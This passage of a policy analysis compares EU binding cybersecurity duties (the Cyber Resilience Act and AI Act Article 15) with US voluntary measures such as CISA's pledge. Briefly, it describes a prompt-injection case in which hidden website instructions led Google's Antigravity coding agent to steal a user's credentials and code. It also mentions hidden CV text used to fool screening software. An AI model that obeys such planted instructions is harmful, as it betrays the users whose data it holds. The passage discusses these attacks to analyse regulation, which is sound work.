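The team identified 30 risks, 26 of them critical or high, and matched them to 65 safeguards. Most of the gaps were in the paperwork, because the safeguard usually existed but nobody had approved the policy or filed the proof. The AI component needed disproportionately many safeguards, 14 for only four risks. The team's three standard methods for finding threats did not cover those specific to AI, such as manipulated prompts and unsafe autonomous actions, so the team took them from a separate catalogue. A company that relies only on the standard methods could therefore miss attacks it must address for deemed compliance.

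The team also rehearsed reporting an exploited vulnerability and drafted the early warning well within 24 hours, but the rehearsal revealed organisational problems. For example, only one person had an account for the reporting platform, and nobody had written down who gives legal approval.

The pilot is weak evidence about companies in general. It covers one product, and three of the five authors work for Clone Systems, which also develops the compliance software they used. No outside auditor checked the results, and the declaration of conformity was still awaiting legal review. Koutidis and colleagues assume that the company can assess the product itself, which is not automatically allowed for class I products. The pilot did not test the product against Article 15 or measure whether it became harder to attack.

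### Whether "appropriate" security is enough

Ludvigsen (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* that Article 15 requires only "appropriate" cybersecurity, which is weaker than state-of-the-art cybersecurity and out of line with the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS 2. The comparison with the Cyber Resilience Act is doubtful, because Annex I of that Act also requires an "appropriate" level. Article 8 of the AI Act also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they meet Article 15, so a provider would struggle to defend an outdated technique as appropriate when better ones are in common use.

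Ludvigsen also argues that several of the attacks in Article 15 are difficult to solve technically, which is harder to answer. If the best available defences against hidden instructions sometimes fail, a company can follow the state of the art and still sell a program that an applicant can fool. The duties to detect and respond to attacks then become more important. For instance, the company could have the program show recruiters any text in a CV that a human reader would not see.

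### How well Article 15 fits AI agents

Article 15 suits a program that scores CVs better than it suits AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy means little when a task has no single correct outcome, as when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance. They also consider the article's list of attacks too narrow because it focuses on tampering with data, models and inputs. Someone who hijacks an agent may do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

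In an attack on Google's coding agent Antigravity, hidden instructions on a website led the agent to steal a user's credentials and code. Article 15 arguably covers the start of that attack, since the website text was an input designed to mislead the model. But the article does not specify how far a provider must limit what a misled agent can do next.

Article 9 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude from its open wording that the attacks listed in Article 15 are only a minimum. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this covers harm that emerges unexpectedly once an agent is in use. The Cyber Resilience Act also helps when the agent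 is installed software. It requires a small attack surface and limits on the damage from an attack, and both are reasons to restrict the agent's permissions.

Article 15 applies to an agent only if it is high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough. If the final version keeps this approach, Article 15 could apply to many general-purpose agents whose providers never designed them for hiring or any other listed use.

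### The state of the technical standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these broad duties into specific tests. The main one for Article 15 is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18282 from two of the European standards bodies. It sets out measures to prevent, detect and respond to each of the five attacks, followed by requirements for testing and documentation. About eleven pages cover the five attacks, but only about one covers threats to generative models, including language models.

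The public enquiry on the draft ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the project page for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). After the enquiry, a draft needs a formal vote and a citation in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a companion draft, also went to enquiry in May.

In 2025 the Commission asked the standards bodies for 41 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act. The general standards on secure development and vulnerability handling are due in August 2026, those for particular product types in October 2026, and the rest in October 2027. A manufacturer that waits for the last group of standards would have about six weeks to apply them before the Act takes full effect.

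A provider that wants deemed compliance would probably need standards from both sets. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the AI draft, states that the draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply jointly with the AI Act and the product laws listed in the AI Act's Annex I. This duty does not extend to the Cyber Resilience Act, because Annex I does not list it.

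Standards are voluntary, so providers can prove compliance with their own evidence. They may use the draft as a checklist, but it gives them no legal presumption of compliance, so an authority can question their methods and results. The Commission can also adopt common specifications where standards are missing. The lack of standards matters most where it rules out self-assessment. The maker of the recruitment program can assess it without any standards, but the maker of the test browser needs a notified body, as does a company selling a high-risk biometric identification system.

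## Whether binding rules secure AI better than the US voluntary approach

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act or Article 15 of the AI Act. A company can sell an AI coding agent in the US without a conformity assessment, a declaration or a fixed support period. For most software, the federal government publishes advice and invites companies to make commitments. Most of the EU's duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare the results of the two approaches directly.

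### The Secure by Design pledge

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the best-known voluntary scheme, the Secure by Design pledge. Signatories promise to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year. These include wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), fewer default passwords, faster patching by customers, and a public policy for receiving reports of flaws. Several goals resemble duties in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act. None of the seven is specific to AI, and the pledge covers only business software.

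The pledge began in May 2024 with 68 companies and had 367 by July 2026, according to the security vendor Bright Defense's blog post *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). There is less evidence of results. After six months, 248 companies had signed, and the CISA adviser Jack Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" reports of concrete progress in an interview for The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, though most signers still had months left before their deadlines. But in June 2025, a month after the first group's deadline, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page linked to reports from only ten companies.

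Some of the changes were substantial. Fortinet began to require automatic security updates for its customers, and Snowflake announced that it would block sign-ins that use only a password. The pledge's contribution is unclear. Snowflake had its own reasons to act after thieves stole data from many of its customers in 2024. CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence", and ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* notes that the agency can do little if signers pursue only the goals they like. Cable wanted an outside organisation to review the signers' progress, but none seems to have done so.

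The three officials who led CISA's Secure by Design work left the agency in 2025 (MeriTalk, *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*). Two of them have since started a software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). CISA is still recovering from major workforce cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*) and has no visible role in the White House's new AI security task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

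### Federal suppliers and NIST's guidance

For a time, starting in September 2022, a White House memorandum required federal agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The rule covered cloud services as well as installed programs.

The White House budget office withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), the office's director, Vought, called the old process "unproven and burdensome". Each agency must now set its own policy. An agency can still demand the attestation or a software bill of materials by contract, but it no longer has to (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

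Lipner disputes the reason for the change in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. SAFECode, the software industry group he heads, did not find the attestation especially burdensome and mainly objected that it covered too few of NIST's practices. He adds that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet them. A small supplier without such a programme might have found the attestation harder.

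NIST's guidance for AI is detailed but voluntary. In 2024 it extended its secure development practices to generative AI, including the protection of training data and model weights. In 2025 it published a revised catalogue of attacks on machine learning and possible defences against them, and a preliminary draft of guidance on applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. A European provider could use much of this material to help show that it complies with Article 15 of the AI Act, especially while the EU's own standards are unfinished.

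### Where US rules already bind

The voluntary approach has large exceptions. Since March 2023, the maker of a medical device that can connect to the internet has had to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities. It must also show reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and the agency can refuse an application that lacks this. The maker of an AI system that reads scans may therefore face US security duties much like those in the Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes medical devices.

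California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. Its law on the most powerful AI models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework covering how they protect unreleased weights. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misleads customers about its security. Many US duties apply only after something has gone wrong. They also depend on the sector, the state or the buyer, whereas the EU sets general conditions for putting a product on sale.

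### The argument for binding duties

The case for the EU's approach rests on four premises.

1. Buyers cannot judge how secure a product is.
2. Vendors do not bear the full cost of the flaws they sell.
3. Penalties change what vendors do.
4. The conduct that the law requires reduces harm.

The first two explain why a market might supply too little security. The other two are needed to show that regulation would improve matters.

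The first premise draws on George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", which *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) applies to the Act. If buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad, they won't pay extra for a good one, and its owner has little reason to sell. Likewise, an AI company that spends heavily on security will struggle to recover the money if buyers can't tell its product from a careless rival's.

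A large customer, such as a bank, can hire testers, send AI vendors a questionnaire and put security terms in the contract. Someone choosing a chatbot app can do none of this, and even the bank can't easily tell whether an attacker tampered with a model's training data.

The CE marking may not fix the problem, because under self-assessment it gives a buyer little more than the seller's own word. Unlike with a voluntary pledge, however, authorities can demand the technical file and fine a manufacturer for a false declaration. This makes self-assessment more credible than a pledge, but only if authorities check some of the files.

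The second premise is easier to defend. When criminals steal a customer's files through a flawed AI assistant, the customer suffers most of the loss. Reputation gives vendors some incentive to prevent this, but victims often never learn which product the criminals exploited. One alternative to security rules is to make vendors pay for the damage but let them choose their own precautions, and the EU is trying that as well.

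### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but because it is a directive, a country that passes its national law late will delay its use there.

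The directive also covers software that people use over the internet. A chatbot that runs only in a browser is outside the Cyber Resilience Act, but its maker can still be liable under the directive. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
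- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

Under the directive, a family may be able to claim the cost of recovering photographs that an intruder wiped by exploiting a flaw in a home assistant. A company that loses its customer database can't claim. A job applicant who loses an offer because a rival manipulated the employer's ranking software can't claim either, because purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, may help in some of these cases.

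The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A breach of security rules makes the defect easier to prove. Courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account when deciding whether a product is defective. They must also presume a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, though the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. Compliance does not prove that a product is free of defects.

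Once Annex I applies, a court might therefore presume that the home assistant was defective if it lacked the required protection against tampering. Lawyers will probably argue over which Annex I requirements concern safety in this sense.

The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a hacker also caused the damage. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the flaw appeared after the sale if the cause was a missing security update that it could have supplied. The directive moves some of the cost of insecure AI to vendors, but it doesn't cover stolen business data or leaked conversations, which are among the most likely harms from a chatbot or coding agent.

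### Whether penalties change conduct

Britain has tried both approaches on the same products. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines for makers of connected consumer devices. Annual surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that the share of manufacturers with a public way to report flaws rose from about one in ten that year to about one in five by 2021. The government then made three of the guidelines law. Since April 2024, manufacturers may not ship devices with a shared default password, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

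The surveys show that the voluntary code left most of the industry unchanged after three years. They do not measure the law's effect, and there seems to be no good measurement of whether attacks on British devices have fallen. The law's duties are also much simpler than the EU's. An inspector can check for a default password in minutes, but no such quick check exists for an AI system's resistance to manipulation.

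The United States has better data. In November 2021, CISA issued a binding order that gave federal civilian agencies deadlines to fix flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Other organisations can use the list but don't have to meet the deadlines. The security-ratings company Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations for *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). It found that the agencies were more than one and a half times as likely as other organisations to meet the deadlines. Across all organisations, the typical listed flaw took 174 days to fix, compared with 621 days for flaws not on the list.

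The comparison is suggestive, but agencies differ from companies in other ways, and CISA helps them find their flaws. Because the order carries no fines, the result supports deadlines and monitoring more than penalties. The order covers users who install patches, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act regulates the companies that write them and sets no fixed deadline for a fix. The result probably applies to ordinary bugs in an AI product, such as a broken login check, but less well to a model that follows hidden instructions, because that flaw may have no complete fix.

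All this assumes that regulators have the staff to check compliance. The EU has little experience with this, and delays in setting up national authorities were one reason it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Companies don't seem ready either. On 10 September 2026, the day before the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began, the German digital industry association Bitkom reported that only three in ten companies were prepared for the Act.

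Weak enforcement would make the EU's system more like a voluntary pledge, but an authority that is understaffed in 2028 could still open a case in 2030, and a competitor or an injured customer could cite the violation in the meantime. Voluntary schemes also need staff, and the people leading CISA's pledge left within a year of its launch.

### What the duties cost and prevent

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it forecast compliance costs of up to about €29 billion, roughly 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. In the same impact assessment, it expected companies to save €180 billion to €290 billion a year from fewer or less damaging security incidents. Even if the Commission overestimated these savings fivefold, they would still exceed the compliance costs.

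But these forecasts come from the Commission, which proposed the law, and nobody has yet tested the assumption that the required conduct prevents that many incidents. The Commission published them two months before ChatGPT came out, and they include no estimate of how much the Act would reduce attacks on AI assistants or agents.

Companies also differ widely around the average of 2%. Bitkom (2026) argues in a position paper that certification is a fixed cost, which a large manufacturer can spread over many units and a new entrant can't. It warns that mobile network operators might then buy from fewer suppliers, which would leave Europe more exposed when one of them fails. Bitkom represents companies that would pay these costs, but the arithmetic is sound. A €100,000 assessment adds €1 per device when spread over 100,000 devices and €100 per device when spread over 1,000.

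On 11 November 2026, two German business groups, the IT association BITMi and patentverein.de, called for the Act to be slimmed down before it applies in full. In their press release, SoftGuide's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken* (2026), they complain that documentation duties tie up staff whom small firms need to develop products. BITMi proposes a "Category Zero" for low-risk software that uses the internet only for updates and is not on the Act's lists of important and critical products. Makers of word processors and spreadsheets, for example, would be exempt from most of the duties.

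The Act takes more account of a product's type and risk than the groups claim. A maker's duties depend on the product's risk assessment and class, and small firms may use a simplified format for the technical documentation. Still, even the maker of a harmless program has to do the paperwork. Category Zero would help such firms and weaken security only modestly, although an offline program can still open a malicious file. It would do little for AI companies whose products send data to a model in the cloud. A language model that runs entirely on a laptop might qualify, even if people used it on confidential documents.

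### AI that finds flaws

Mayoral-Vilches objects to the fourth premise for a different reason. He thinks the Act requires conduct that made sense in 2022 but is now outdated because AI agents can find and exploit flaws. He identifies four assumptions behind the Act's reliance on process.

1. Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
2. A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale.
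3. Exploitation is rare and distinct enough to notice.
4. Fixes keep pace with discovery.

In his view, AI only strains the first assumption. The Act never required manufacturers to fix every flaw at once, so a company with thousands of reports can rank them by risk and document its choices. CISA is adapting similarly. It has ended its weekly vulnerability roundups to help companies prioritise among a flood of AI-generated bug reports, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026).

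He argues that AI defeats the other three. A product may have no known exploitable flaws at launch, but an AI agent can find one a week later for around $100, and the conformity assessment remains valid although the product is no longer secure. If automated attacks become constant, a duty to report "active exploitation" could cover almost everything, or almost nothing if the attacks leave few traces. Patches may also come too late. In the data Mayoral-Vilches uses, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

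His remedy is continuous conformity, in which an AI defender tests and protects the product for as long as it is in use. His company, Alias Robotics, sells such a defender. In the company's controlled tests, the defender cut the share of objectives that an AI attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robot lawn mower, though an independent test would be more persuasive.

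Figures from 2026 support parts of his argument. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November and linked most of the surge to AI, which fits his claim about the first assumption. But the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4%, or some 1,400 in 100,000, so the reporting duty still applies to only a small minority. The third assumption has therefore held up better than he expected, at least for detected exploitation, although the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled.

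The fourth assumption looks weaker. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) described a review of the AI company Anthropic's public list of flaws that its models had found. The reviewers counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The count does not show how long the maintainers had had the reports or whether any attacker knew of the flaws, so it is evidence of a backlog but not that attackers exploit flaws before maintainers fix them. His own exploitation data are also limited, because they cover only flaws that attackers did exploit, and most of the fall in the median came before capable AI agents existed.

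He is too harsh on the Act when he discusses the second assumption. The manufacturer's duties continue throughout the support period, and authorities can act against even a compliant product. He is right that a leap in attackers' abilities does not trigger a new conformity assessment. Even so, his argument doesn't favour the US approach, because a yearly pledge relies on the same assumptions and he wants the EU to add duties.

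### The case for voluntary measures

The most obvious advantage of the voluntary approach is speed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full more than five years after it was proposed. CISA went from its first Secure by Design guidance to a signed pledge in thirteen months. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI finds (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

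A quick announcement does not guarantee quick action, though. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, published a letter calling for faster defences against AI-enabled attacks, and more than 200 had soon signed it. According to the opinion piece *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), the letter contains no deadlines, budgets or measurable targets, and several signatories sell the defences it recommends. The piece suggests that customers use contract renewals to hold vendors to what the letter says. That could work for large customers, but they were already the best protected.

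The argument for flexibility is stronger for AI than for routers, because defences against manipulated inputs change quickly and a rule that prescribed today's best technique could soon be out of date. The EU's laws mostly avoid this problem by requiring only an "appropriate" result, but this leaves companies unsure what an authority will accept. Harmonised standards would reduce that uncertainty but could restore some rigidity, because companies have an incentive to follow a standard even after better methods appear.

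Supporters of the voluntary approach also worry about innovation. A start-up that spends its first months on a technical file has less time to improve its product, and some companies may launch later in Europe or not at all. This burden is real but hard to measure. It also falls on American companies that sell in the EU, so a start-up selling there can't avoid it by moving to California. Many of these American companies will presumably build one version of an app for both markets, giving their American users the same patches and safer default settings. If so, comparing security in the EU and the US after 2027 will tend to understate what the EU's rules achieve.
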